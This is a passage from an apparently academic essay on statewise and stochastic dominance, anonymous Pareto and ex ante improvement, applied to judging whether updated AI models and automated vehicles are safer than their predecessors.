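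Bales and colleagues reply that the dollar is obviously worth taking in the one-box game only because it improves the outcome in every state. To separate the two explanations, they replace the coin with a die, so that the single box holds skiing on a six and the beach on any other number. The dollar is still obviously worth taking. But in the two-box game, if skiing goes into the right box only on a six, prospectism permits either box, and they find this mismatch surprising. A defender of Hare can answer that the left box now gives a five-in-six chance of skiing and the right box only one in six, so the chooser may have a reason to take the left box that she lacked before.

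### Arguments for going state by state

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, describes a donor who must deliver cash to either a meals programme for the homeless or an arts programme in a school. The two are on a par. One office lies to the east and the other to the west, but the donor can't remember which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is heading east and would welcome a lift. Schoenfield argues:

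1. If you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either.
2. The donor is certain of this, because a lift is too small an improvement to break the tie between the programmes.
3. So the donor may drive west.

Premise 1 is half of a principle she calls LINK. The other half requires you to choose an option if you are certain it will bring about more value. She defends LINK by arguing that decision theory is for getting valuable outcomes, and that we use expected value only as a guide to them when we're uncertain. A theory that requires the donor to drive east requires something the donor knows will bring about nothing better.

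Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, *Competitiveness*, under which an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's. They argue for it by analogy with statewise dominance. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, objects that the analogy fails. If two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, they are effectively the same, so if one is permissible, both are. But if their outcomes are merely on a par in every state, the options may still differ by something the agent cares about, such as a dollar.

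Doody also doubts that decision theory must respect LINK to do its job. Evidential decision theory, a well-known version of expected utility theory, violates it in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to what it expects you to choose. Also, someone who takes the right box can explain the choice by mentioning the dollar, while someone who takes the left box has no comparable explanation.

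But Doody rejects prospectism because of a different case. Suppose she can either pay 10 cents for the right box or roll a die for free. She gets the left box if she rolls a one and the right box otherwise. On a two or higher, rolling gives her the same holiday as paying and leaves her 10 cents better off. On a one, it gives her the other holiday and no dollar, and she has no preference between that and what paying would have given her. So rolling is never worse and is better five times in six. Prospectism still forbids it, because rolling adds about 83 cents to the holiday on average and paying adds 90. Stochastic dominance ranks neither option above the other, because only rolling can give her a full dollar and only paying guarantees her 90 cents, so the case doesn't count against it.

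### The case against the statewise principle

Francis and Gustafsson argue that state-by-state principles of this kind are false. Their target is *Statewise Maximality*, the principle that an agent may fail to prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which she would prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's.

One argument for the principle is that she may defer to her better-informed self, who wouldn't prefer the right box. But deferring can be a mistake. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. However the coin lands, her informed self will prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet if the odds are poor she should refuse both. A defender of deference must explain why she may copy her informed self's lack of preference for the right box but not its preference for betting.

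Schoenfield's argument, that decision theory should serve our concern for outcomes, needs a fuller answer. Francis and Gustafsson share the concern, but they deny that a state is neutral whenever she prefers neither outcome in it. If such states were neutral, a gamble that did better in one state and was on a par in the others would be better overall. Consider three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
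|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | skiing + $1 | beach | skiing |
| Gamble 2 | skiing | skiing + $1 | beach |
| Gamble 3 | beach | skiing | skiing + $1 |

Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in state 1, and their outcomes are on a par in every other state. Gamble 2 compares with gamble 3 in the same way, and so does gamble 3 with gamble 1. She would therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, although all three give the same chances of the same outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson note that Bader published a similar example that doesn't quite work. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden finds the same kind of cycle in ethical principles that are worded with "not worse" where they should have "at least as good".

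Weak principles such as Competitiveness avoid the cycle because they permit choices without requiring any preference. Francis and Gustafsson argue against these principles by looking at the considerations behind the agent's preferences. Suppose the prizes are a career in law, which pays better, and a career in poetry, which is more fulfilling. A coin decides which career each option brings, and one option, the sweetened one, adds a dollar to the salary. The two options are equally good in terms of fulfilment, and the sweetened one is better in terms of money, so everything the agent cares about, taken together, favours the sweetened option.

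#### Swapping outcomes two at a time

Their direct argument doesn't depend on counting considerations. She is *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes if she doesn't mind which comes on heads and which on tails. Francis and Gustafsson assume that she is coin-flip indifferent whenever one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about. For example, she shouldn't mind whether she gets skiing on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. They also assume that her preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two gambles, she ignores any state in which they have the same outcome (the *Sure-Thing Principle*).

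Now take three equally likely states, and let "nothing" be worse than either holiday in every respect:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | skiing | beach | nothing |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | beach | skiing |
| Gamble 3 | beach | nothing | skiing |
| Gamble 4 | beach | skiing | nothing |

Each row differs from the one above by a single swap between a holiday and nothing. She is indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give nothing in state 3, so we can ignore that state. Otherwise they differ only by a swap of skiing and the beach, so she must be coin-flip indifferent between the two holidays, even though she can't rank them.

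Without its dollar, the right box would be the left box with the holidays swapped, so she would be indifferent between them. Adding the dollar improves the right box in both states, so by transitivity she must prefer it to the left box. This contradicts Statewise Maximality.

This argument is harder to reject than Hare's, because its assumption about coin flips covers only outcomes that are easy to compare. Rejecting that assumption would mean giving up most reasoning from chances. An opponent could more plausibly reject the Sure-Thing Principle. Lederman (2023) shows that Independence, the corresponding axiom for gambles described by their probabilities, conflicts with another plausible principle, *Negative Dominance*, when preferences are incomplete. Under Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one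 possible outcome of the second. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, rejects Independence and shows that the resulting theory is consistent.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. Suppose someone can choose between a job with $160,000 and 35 days' holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, she should prefer the fixed offer, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's outcomes.

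### Russell's revision

Russell accepts Stochasticism but shows that the usual definition of stochastic dominance can fail when outcomes aren't real numbers. In one example, Inga wants good coffee and a quiet café, and can't say which matters more. One café, the Percolator, always has both when it is open. The other, Quixote's, is always open but sometimes burns the coffee or fills up with a church group.

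| | Both | Coffee only | Quiet only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

For every outcome in the table, the Percolator is at least as likely as Quixote's to give Inga something at least as good, so it dominates by the usual definition. But if getting neither coffee nor quiet is bad enough, Quixote's is clearly the better choice. The usual definition fails here because it leaves out the probability of getting at least one of the two, which is 1 at Quixote's but only 2/3 at the Percolator. The increasing sets introduced earlier include this combined threshold, so a definition that uses them handles the case correctly.

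Even comparing the probabilities of increasing sets can fail when the order on outcomes is complicated enough. Suppose Lexy cares about love and money, but any increase in love, however small, matters more to her than any amount of money. Her amount of love will be a random number between 0 and 1 whatever she does, and she can also pick up a $100 bill. She should obviously take it, but every increasing set has the same probability whether she does or not. Each set has a threshold amount of love, and money affects whether an outcome is in the set only when love exactly equals that threshold, which has probability zero.

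Russell therefore uses the coupling itself as the definition of dominance. One distribution dominates another if some joint distribution pairs their outcomes so that the first is never worse. This avoids the mistakes about Inga and Lexy, and it still favours the right box, since we can pair skiing plus a dollar with skiing, and the beach plus a dollar with the beach. The revision also corrects the claim, made by both Tarsney and Bader, about rearranging states to get statewise dominance. Under the usual definition, that claim fails for Inga, because no rearrangement removes the Percolator's one-in-three chance of neither.

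### Unbounded utility

Stochasticism is harder to defend when utilities have no upper limit. Russell lists Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) among its critics in cases involving infinity. Their result concerns *equivalent random variables*, which are gambles with the same distribution. The St Petersburg game illustrates the problem. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and gamble $Z$ pays $2^n$ units of utility if this takes $n$ tosses. We then toss a second coin. Gamble $X$ pays $2^{n+1}$ if the second coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, while gamble $Y$ pays 2 on heads and $2^{n+1}$ on tails.

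| Tosses needed | $Z$ | $X$ and $Y$, second coin heads | $X$ and $Y$, second coin tails | $X + Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 and 2 | 2 and 16 | 18 |

The gambles $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so Stochasticism implies that they are equally good. But in every state, $X + Y = 2Z + 2$.

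Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane add the assumption that if she is indifferent between two gambles, she is also indifferent between their difference and nothing. She is then indifferent between $X - Z$ and nothing, and between $Z - Y$ and nothing, so she is indifferent between $X - Z$ and $Z - Y$. By the same assumption, she must be indifferent between their difference, $X + Y - 2Z$, and nothing. But $X + Y - 2Z$ is a gain of 2 in every state, which is better than nothing.

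This can't happen when average utilities are finite, as they are if utility is bounded. The three gambles would then have the same average, so $X + Y - 2Z$ would average zero and couldn't be a sure gain. With unbounded utility, she has to give up Stochasticism, the assumption about differences, or the preference for a sure gain. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give up Stochasticism, so that preferences no longer depend only on the probabilities and utilities of outcomes. Someone who finds Stochasticism more convincing could reject the assumption about differences instead.

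### When the outcomes are real numbers

When outcomes are real numbers, such as scores or sums of money, statewise and stochastic dominance never rank two gambles in opposite orders, in these disputes or elsewhere. By the easy half of Strassen's theorem, a gamble that statewise dominates another also stochastically dominates it. This holds even for the St Petersburg gambles, none of which statewise dominates another.

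Schoenfield's LINK and Bales and colleagues' Competitiveness also do not permit anyone to choose the Heads ticket over the Tails ticket. LINK applies only when the chooser is certain how the two results compare, and Competitiveness applies only when an option is no worse than the other in any state. Neither principle applies here because each ticket pays more on one side of the coin.

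## Pareto improvement and the duty to do no harm

Someone who buys the Tails ticket and then sees heads has lost a bet she had good reason to make. Suppose instead that the payoffs go to two different people. One policy gives Hana $1 and Tom nothing, and another gives Tom $2 and Hana nothing. The second policy's distribution of payoffs dominates the first's, but Hana loses her dollar in the switch, and she never had a chance of getting Tom's $2. To call the switch an improvement, we have to say that Tom's gain makes up for Hana's loss, a judgment we don't have to make when one person chooses between gambles.

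### Pareto improvement with the names rearranged

If person $i$ scores $x_i$ before a change and $y_i$ after it, the change is a Pareto improvement when $y_i \ge x_i$ for every $i$, with strict inequality for at least one. This compares each person only with themselves, so it doesn't matter whether a score of 5 is worth the same to two users. Fish (2018), in *Against Anonymous Pareto*, explains that Pareto improvements are appealing because people generally think they have no moral downside, since every reason counts in favour of the change.

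The *anonymous* version lets us rearrange the names first. It ranks $y$ above $x$ if $y$ is a Pareto improvement on $x$ or on some permutation of $x$. In symbols, there must be a reassignment $\sigma$ of people to places such that

$$y_i \ge x_{\sigma(i)} \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{with strict inequality for at least one.}$$

Some writers call this the Suppes-Sen grading principle, after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen.

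In the reshuffled world, the user who scored 1 takes the place of the user who scored 10, and everyone else moves down one place. Each user's new score is half a point above the old score of the place they now hold, so the change passes the anonymous test. It isn't a Pareto improvement, because nine users lose. Reversing the change wouldn't be one either, because the user who gained 9.5 points would lose them.

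Saposnik (1983) shows in *On evaluating income distributions* that the anonymous principle is equivalent to *rank dominance*, which compares the poorest person before with the poorest person after, then the second poorest, and so on. For a fixed population, rank dominance is the sorted-list test for first-order dominance, and the equivalence is Strassen's theorem applied to people instead of states.

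The population has to be fixed. If the user who scored 1 leaves the service, the remaining nine score 2 to 10, and their distribution dominates the old one even though nobody has gained anything. The anonymous version also requires scores that mean the same thing for different people. Star ratings don't meet this requirement if some users rate more generously than others.

Saposnik also proves that if no attainable alternative rank-dominates a distribution, that distribution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no attainable change would be a Pareto improvement. The converse holds if and only if the set of attainable distributions meets a symmetry condition that Saposnik calls equal opportunity. Roughly, if a distribution is attainable, so is any reassignment of its outcomes among the same people. Under that condition, a developer who can produce the reshuffled world can also produce the shifted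 one, where everyone gains, and so has no need to make nine users worse off. Software updates rarely offer this choice. For example, a developer who can build a model that suits beginners and confuses experts can't necessarily build one that does the reverse.

### Impartiality

Welfare economists usually defend anonymity by saying that it shouldn't matter who has which income. Davidson (2006), in a dictionary article also called *Stochastic Dominance*, imagines a rich man and a poor man exchanging everything they own, after which social welfare should be the same. If a measure of welfare applies the same increasing function to each person's income and adds up the results, then by the utility condition it ranks any distribution above those it dominates.

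For much the same reason, Arndt, Siersbæk and Østerdal (2015), in *Multidimensional first-order dominance comparisons of population wellbeing*, call a dominating distribution "unambiguously better". The phrase suits a comparison between two countries, where the two distributions describe different people. But they also recommend the method for comparisons over time, where many of the same people appear in both distributions. The phrase is too strong there, because a sum of functions of income doesn't show whether anyone's income fell.

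Davidson's article contains a related slip. When a rich person gives some money to a poorer one and stays richer, the new distribution doesn't dominate the old one at first order. Davidson considers this correct under the Pareto principle because the richer person is worse off. But dominance doesn't rule out harm to the richer person. If incomes of 1 and 10 become 4 and 7, the new distribution doesn't dominate because nobody has 10 or more. If the poorer person's income instead rises to 10.5 and the richer person's falls to 1, the new distribution dominates, even though the richer person has lost 9 rather than 3.

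Fish replies to the argument from impartiality that people can count equally without their places being interchangeable. Suppose a doctor can give either one patient twenty more years of life or another patient twenty-one. By Anonymous Pareto, giving the twenty-one years is better. Many people are uncomfortable with choosing who lives on the basis of one extra year. Some philosophers explain this by treating the extra year as an "irrelevant utility", and others say it is too small to outweigh the unfairness to the other patient. Fish argues instead that even if two people's interests count equally, an option that is better than benefiting one need not be better than benefiting the other. People are owed due consideration as well as equal consideration, so it isn't enough to show that nobody was given special weight because of who they are.

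A defender can answer that this example is unusually hard because each patient stands to lose everything. If the choice were between twenty years for one patient and forty for the other, fewer people would be indifferent. This reply weakens the objection in cases with large net gains, but it relies on weighing one patient's gain against the other's loss, which anonymous Pareto was supposed to avoid.

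### Deriving the anonymous version

The earlier derivation of dominance from anonymity used all ten users. Fish's smallest example needs only two people:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 |
| Baseline with the names exchanged | 2 | 1 |
| New policy | 3 | 1 |

Anonymity makes the first two rows equally good. The third row is better than the second because Ann gains and Ben is unaffected, so it is also better than the first. This seems to justify a change that harms Ben without weighing his loss against Ann's gain, because the only comparison between different scores involves Ann alone.

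In the first step, exchanging the names takes a point from Ben and gives one to Ann. Calling the two rows equally good therefore means judging that Ann's gain exactly makes up for Ben's loss. Someone who denies that one person's gain can cancel another's loss will reject this step, and may say instead that the rows are on a par. The derivation then fails, because when two options are on a par, slightly improving one need not make it better than the other, as in the puzzle of the two holiday boxes.

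Rejecting anonymity also has a drawback, because which world is better can then depend on which came first. The evaluator who counts each loss from the status quo three times as heavily as each gain refuses the move to the reshuffled world, because the move scores −4. If the reshuffled world is already in place, the evaluator also refuses to move back, because that move scores 4.5 − 28.5 = −24. By this standard, two companies with the same users and the same two models could each be right to keep their current model, even if they use different ones.

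That may be acceptable, because users build habits and businesses around the system they already use, and a company may have promised them that it will keep working. Neither is true of a system that nobody has relied on. These reasons for treating the existing system differently are weaker when the status quo is unfair. Fish allows that even a true Pareto improvement might be morally neutral, or a change for the worse, if it starts from a sufficiently unjust position.

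Saposnik takes the idea of rank dominance from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, while Fish says that nobody can defend anonymous Pareto on strictly Rawlsian grounds. In the table, the lowest score is 1 under both the baseline and the new policy, so a rule based only on the worst-off person's score ranks them equally. The new policy also increases inequality without helping whoever is worst off, which Rawls might call unjust. But the same complaint applies to an ordinary Pareto improvement from (1, 2) to (1, 3), so it isn't specifically an objection to ignoring names. If the rule breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest scores, the new policy ranks higher, and this version of the Rawlsian rule agrees with rank dominance.

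### Choice behind a veil of ignorance

Another argument is based on which distribution people would choose if they didn't know their place in it. Suppose each of the ten users thinks they are equally likely to hold any place. Each world is then a lottery over its ten scores, and the reshuffled world's lottery stochastically dominates the baseline's, so everyone who prefers higher scores should choose the reshuffled world.

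This turns a choice between distributions into a choice between gambles, where the case for dominance is very strong. The objection, which philosophers call the separateness of persons, is that the users aren't one person. A gambler who risks losing half a point for a chance of gaining 9.5 bears the loss or enjoys the gain herself. When the veil lifts, nine users have lost and a different user has gained. The choice behind the veil may still have been rational, but we need a further reason to treat it as binding on people who can now see where they stand.

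The argument may also support more than its users want. As Fish notes, someone behind the veil who maximises expected welfare would prefer (3, 0) to (1, 1), since the average is 1.5 instead of 1. Anonymous Pareto doesn't rank (3, 0) above (1, 1), because the lowest score falls from 1 to 0 however the scores are rearranged. A defender can reply that dominance identifies the choices all self-interested people behind the veil would agree on, whatever their attitude to risk. That is a good reason to require dominance rather than just a higher average, but it doesn't answer the objection about separate persons.

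### Prospects before the change and results after it

The veil is imaginary, but real users often don't know how an update will affect them. When outcomes are uncertain, economists distinguish two kinds of Pareto improvement. A change is an improvement *ex ante* (beforehand) if it worsens nobody's prospects and improves someone's, given what is known at the time. It is an improvement *ex post* (afterwards) if nobody ends up worse off. Per-user expected improvement is one way to make the ex ante version precise, with prospects measured by the average score.

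Suppose the ten users don't know their own baseline scores or which of them the update will help. Each can accept the update on the grounds just given, even knowing that they have a 90 per cent chance of being among the nine who lose. Accepting isn't a mistake, since the expected change is still +0.5, but their acceptance depends on caring only about the final score. A user who minds a loss three times as much as a gain will refuse.

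Fish writes that anything superior under anonymous Pareto is also ex ante Pareto superior, but not the reverse. This implication holds if everyone is equally likely to occupy each place. It fails for people who know which place they occupy, because their prospects are no longer uncertain.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) suggests that a lot may follow from judging changes by prospects. Its main new axiom applies stochastic dominance to each person's own prospects, but only for people who are certain to exist. Together with a dominance condition on society's ranking, this leads to the rule of maximising the expected total of everyone's welfare. Under that rule, the reshuffled world is better because the total rises by 5, and it doesn't matter that one user receives all of the gain. So someone who accepts improved prospects as a justification,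 but also objects separately to harming people, has to say which of the other premises they reject.

### When the losers can be predicted

The consent argument works only while users don't know whether they will gain or lose, and a developer can often find out more about this than users know. In the earlier example of a service with two equally large groups, the update raised the overall success rate but lowered group B's from 90 to 70 per cent. A user who accepts the update without knowing their group would refuse it if they knew they were in group B. If the groups are speakers of two languages, every user can tell which group they are in once someone publishes the figures for each language.

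*The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person, so the ex ante principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions are acceptable. For example, "a randomly chosen user" may have better prospects under an update while "the longest-standing customer" has worse ones, and both descriptions may refer to the same person. A developer who wants to claim that everyone's prospects have improved can usually find a description vague enough to make the claim true.

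One remedy is to judge prospects by everything the developer knows, or could easily find out, about each user. A user who would have refused the change if told the developer's test results hasn't meaningfully accepted it. But the more an evaluator knows, the fewer changes pass. If the test results predicted every user's outcome perfectly, each user's prospect would be the same as their outcome, and only an ex post Pareto improvement would pass. The ex ante rule is more permissive than the ex post rule only to the extent that nobody can tell in advance who will lose.

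Predictability matters even more when updates are frequent. Suppose a company makes a hundred updates, each of which raises one user in ten by 9.5 points and lowers the rest by 0.5. If the winners are drawn at random each time, the average user ends up 50 points ahead, and only about 2 per cent of users end up behind. If the same tenth wins every time, the other nine-tenths each end up 50 points behind. The argument that users will gain in the long run is quite good in the first case but false for most users in the second, even though the change in the pooled distribution may look equally favourable at each step.

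### Growth of places and growth of people

Economists who study incomes face the same problem and use two kinds of curve to graph it. A *growth incidence curve* divides the population into, say, ten groups by income at the start and again at the end, and shows how much the income of each tenth grew. The poorest tenth at the end may not contain the same people as at the start. If the curve is nowhere negative and somewhere positive, and the groups are small enough, then no quantile has fallen and the new distribution dominates the old one. A *non-anonymous* curve instead shows income growth for the people who started in each tenth, wherever they ended up.

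For the reshuffled world, the two curves look like this at four points:

| Starting score | Growth at that rank | Growth for the user who started there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50% | +950% |
| 2 | +25% | −25% |
| 5 | +10% | −10% |
| 10 | +5% | −5% |

Grimm (2006), in *Removing the anonymity axiom in assessing pro-poor growth*, gives an example where growth looks better for the poor when the same people are followed over time. Half of the population is poor and half is rich. The poor rise above the old income of the rich, and the rich fall to exactly the old income of the poor. The usual measures compare incomes by rank, so they show no gain for the bottom half and some gain for the top half, and they don't count this as growth that favours the poor. But the people who started poor gained more than the original income gap between the two groups. Grimm also cites the economist Martin Ravallion's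 observation that critics of globalisation tend to look at losers among the poor while its supporters look at the overall distribution, which may explain why they disagree about the same trade reforms.

Official statistics often can't track the same people over time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reports that from 2000 to 2024 real income grew faster for households at the bottom of the distribution than for those at the top. This finding describes positions in the distribution, not particular households. BEA uses a survey that samples different households over time, and it notes that the data for curves that follow the same people aren't available. A company has the same problem when its A/B test shows each user only one version.

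Berman and Bourguignon (2020), in *Mobility and Inequality in US Growth, 1968–2018*, used a survey that has followed American families since the late 1960s. The curves by position generally slope upwards, since higher incomes grew faster and inequality rose. The curves by person are flat or slope downwards over the same periods. If the logarithms of incomes follow a joint normal distribution, the difference has a simple formula. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ be the standard deviations of log income at the start and the end, $\rho$ the correlation between a person's two log incomes, $m$ the average growth, and $z_p$ the standard normal quantile at rank $p$. Then growth is approximately

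$$\text{by position: } m + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,z_p, \qquad \text{by person: } m + (\rho\sigma' - \sigma)\,z_p.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.10, the spread rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the correlation is 0.6. Log income at the tenth percentile falls by about 0.03, but the people who started there gain 0.43 on average. Log income at the ninetieth percentile rises by 0.23, but the people who started there lose 0.23 on average.

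The curve by person slopes upwards only if $\rho\sigma'$ exceeds $\sigma$. For all workers aged 20 to 55 between 2006 and 2016, Berman and Bourguignon estimate a correlation of 0.58 between starting and final ranks. By the formula, the spread of log incomes would have had to grow by about two-thirds in those ten years for the curve to slope upwards. For full-time workers aged 35 to 40, with each income averaged over several years to reduce errors, the correlation is 0.83, and the spread would have had to grow by only about a fifth.

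The downward slope is weaker evidence that growth favoured poor people than it first appears. People who start at the bottom can only move up in rank and people at the top can only move down, so changes in rank alone tilt the curve. Recording errors do the same, because a person whose income was recorded as too low in the first survey will seem to have risen by the second. Averaging over several years and restricting the ages flattened the curves. Each point is also an average, so a positive value for a tenth of the population doesn't mean that everyone in it gained. Berman and Bourguignon note that one person often moves up while the person ranked just above moves down.

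An evaluation must also specify which people to follow. Lo Bue and Palmisano (2020), in *The Individual Poverty Incidence of Growth*, note that a measure focused on people who were poor at the start misses those whom growth made poor. Their index covers both groups and counts the changes of people who were never poor as zero. For Indonesia, it is 1.33 for 1993–2000, 0.77 for 2000–2007 and 1.02 for 2007–2014. The earliest period ranks first on this index, but it no longer clearly beats the latest one when they look separately at people who were poor at the end.

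The choice matters just as much for software. In the reshuffled world, the two users with the lowest scores at the start rise from an average of 1.5 to 6, while the two with the lowest scores at the end fall from an average of 2.5 to 2. If a company checked only whether an update helped the users who were worst served beforehand, it would report a large gain and miss the losses. Bourguignon, in *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, argues more generally that "status quo matters" and that a welfare measure should account for where people started as well as where they finished.

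### The strict rule against harm

The strictest way to respect the status quo is to adopt a new policy only if no user ends up worse off than under the old one. This rule gives every user a veto, and it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

A rule against making any user worse off would also stop almost every change. Suppose an update has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harming each user, independently of the others. With 100,000 users, the chance that it harms nobody is about 1 in 22,000. Sheng and Lu found negative flips in every comparison they made. If answers are sampled at random, a company could break the rule even by replacing a model with an exact copy, because some users would get a worse answer. And an A/B test usually can't establish that the fraction made worse is zero, so a developer could seldom be sure of complying.

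Refusing the change also harms people, if missing a benefit counts as a harm. In the ten-user example, the rule keeps one user at 1 who could have had 10.5, to spare nine others a loss of half a point each. Defenders of the rule have to say that taking something away is much worse than failing to provide it. That is plausible when users had a right to what they lost, but less so when the old system favoured them unfairly, for instance by ranking their job applications above equally good ones. Correcting that bias makes them worse off, but few people would let them veto the correction.

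There are several ways to weaken the rule without giving it up.

#### Compensation

The user who gains 9.5 in the reshuffled world could give each of the others 0.5 and still be 5 points ahead. That user would then have 6 and everyone else would be back to their old score, which is a Pareto improvement. For a fixed population, a dominating policy always raises the average, so total gains exceed total losses and the winners can compensate the losers, if what they gained can be transferred.

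Users who get better answers to medical questions can't transfer that benefit to users who get worse ones, as they could with money. A company could offer refunds, but it would need to know who had lost, and users would have a reason to claim a loss. Economists sometimes approve a change if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they don't. This test is much easier to satisfy than one that requires actual compensation, but it can leave the losers worse off.

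#### A right to keep the old version

If both versions stay available and each user picks the one that suits them, nobody has to end up worse off. In the reshuffled world, one user would switch and nine would stay. The average would be 6.45, compared with 6 if everyone were moved. The company needs less information than it would to compensate users who lose out, because it doesn't have to identify them.

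The reply requires users to identify themselves, and someone who compares two models with random outputs on a handful of questions may well pick the wrong one. Keeping an old model running costs money, and a right to keep it that expires after a year only postpones the losses. The reply also assumes that a user's choice affects nobody else. If an update makes a model refuse to help with fraud, the users most eager to keep the old version are those who used it for fraud, and the people they would cheat have no say.

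#### A limit on the size of losses

A developer might instead allow losses up to some small amount, reasoning that a trivial loss to one person shouldn't block a large gain to another. Some philosophers similarly think that one extra year of life is too small a difference to decide whom a doctor saves.

With a limit of half a point, the reshuffled world is acceptable, and so is the version in which 999 out of 1,000 users lose. The limit restricts only how much each person loses, so a developer who also cares how many people lose needs a second limit on the fraction made worse off.

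Small losses also add up. A user who loses half a point in each of ten updates is 5 points behind, although no single update broke the limit. We can prevent this by measuring every loss from a fixed starting point, such as the version the user signed up for. But this protects users less as models improve. A user who has gained 4 points since signing up could lose all 4 in the next update without the limit being broken, and would have good reason to complain.

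## Which guarantee each safety claim needs

Some safety claims are about rates of harm in a population, and others are about particular people. The table lists seven such claims about new systems, with the weakest condition under which each is true. "Dominance" here means that the new system's pooled distribution of harm dominates the baseline's, with harm counted in the same unit and over the same mix of cases as in the claim.

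| Claim | Weakest notion that supports it | Does dominance suffice? | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is no more frequent | The chance of exceeding one fixed threshold is no higher | Yes | Rates of severe harm in two separate samples |
| Average harm is lower | Lower expected cost | Yes | Average cost in two separate samples |
| No group of users is worse off | An average at least as good within each group | No | The same, with group membership recorded |
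| No user has worse prospects | Per-user expected improvement | No | Repeated outcomes for each user, or for users alike in everything that matters |
| No prompt that was handled safely is now handled unsafely | No negative flips from safe to unsafe | No | Several answers from both models to the same prompts |
| No episode is catastrophic | An absolute limit on the new system | Only if the baseline is never catastrophic | An argument from the system's design; a clean record only limits the rate |
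| This person would not have been injured under the old system | A comparison of one episode under both systems | No | A reconstruction of the episode and a model of the old system |

There is little dispute about claims on how often severe harm occurs and how much harm occurs on average. Stochastic dominance implies both, but a developer making only these claims doesn't have to show dominance. Both claims may hold for a medical chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers but more mildly annoying ones, even though it doesn't dominate the old version.

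### Groups, users and prompts

Pooled dominance can hide a group that got worse, so a developer has to check each group separately, which takes a lot of data when the harm is rare. If one conversation in a thousand causes harm under the old model, the developer needs about 50,000 conversations from each group under each model to show that the group's rate hasn't risen by more than half. A test of that size has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing an update that raises the rate by half, and an 80 per cent chance of passing an update that changes nothing. Speakers of a less common language may not hold that many conversations during a test.

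When a developer compares many groups, some will look worse off by chance, so it should name the groups in advance and state the largest rise in harm it will tolerate. Taken literally, "no group is worse off" rules out even the smallest rise, and no sample can establish that.

Evidence about each user's prospects is even scarcer, because most people never suffer a rare harm under either system, so a developer has to argue from how the harm arises. If any user might trigger the faults that cause it, and an update removes some of those faults and adds no new ones, then everyone's prospects improve.

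A developer can run the old and new models on the same stored prompts. But if the models sample their answers, "handled safely" has to mean something like "unsafe in fewer than one run in a thousand". The new model can then break the rule because its rate of unsafe answers to one prompt rose from 0.9 to 1.1 per thousand, which hardly matters. On another prompt, the rate can rise from 2 to 500 per thousand without breaking the rule, because the old model had already failed that prompt. A model that refuses every request also passes, so the rule is only useful alongside a test of helpfulness.

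### A ban on catastrophe

Let $c$ be the cost above which harm counts as catastrophic. A ban requires

$$P(C_{\text{new}} > c) = 0,$$

or, in a version that someone could test, a probability of at most some small $\varepsilon$. The baseline appears in neither condition, whereas dominance is always relative to it.

If an old AI agent deletes a customer's database in one job out of 1,000, a new agent that stochastically dominates it might still do so in one job out of 2,000, or about 500 times in a million jobs. An agent without permission to delete anything would meet a ban on such deletions, but it might fail more of the small jobs and so not dominate the old agent. Neither dominance nor meeting the ban implies the other, except that if the baseline never causes a catastrophe, an agent that dominates it can't either.

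A clean record can't establish a probability of zero. If $n$ independent episodes contain no catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. Three million clean episodes lower that limit to about one in a million, but at that rate a billion episodes would include about a thousand catastrophes. The missing permission is better evidence, because it makes the catastrophe impossible if the permission system works.

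Episodes may also fail together. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before a company can withdraw it. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars. Under the old software, each car has a 2-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. Under the new software, the chance is 1 in 10,000, but all the cars fail at once. The new software dominates when failures are counted per car, but not when they are counted per day, because a failure of the entire fleet used to be practically impossible and now happens about once in 27 years.

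Regulators don't always separate absolute limits from relative ones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compares the rules for automated vehicles in several jurisdictions. UN and EU rules require freedom from "unreasonable" risk, and a risk counts as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. One German regulation also allows the general level of risk typical of local traffic, but elsewhere it requires officials to revoke a permit if they can't rule out hazards to life and limb. Nolte and colleagues point out that this requirement, taken literally, prohibits automated vehicles altogether, because some risk always remains.

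### Driverless cars and the positive risk balance

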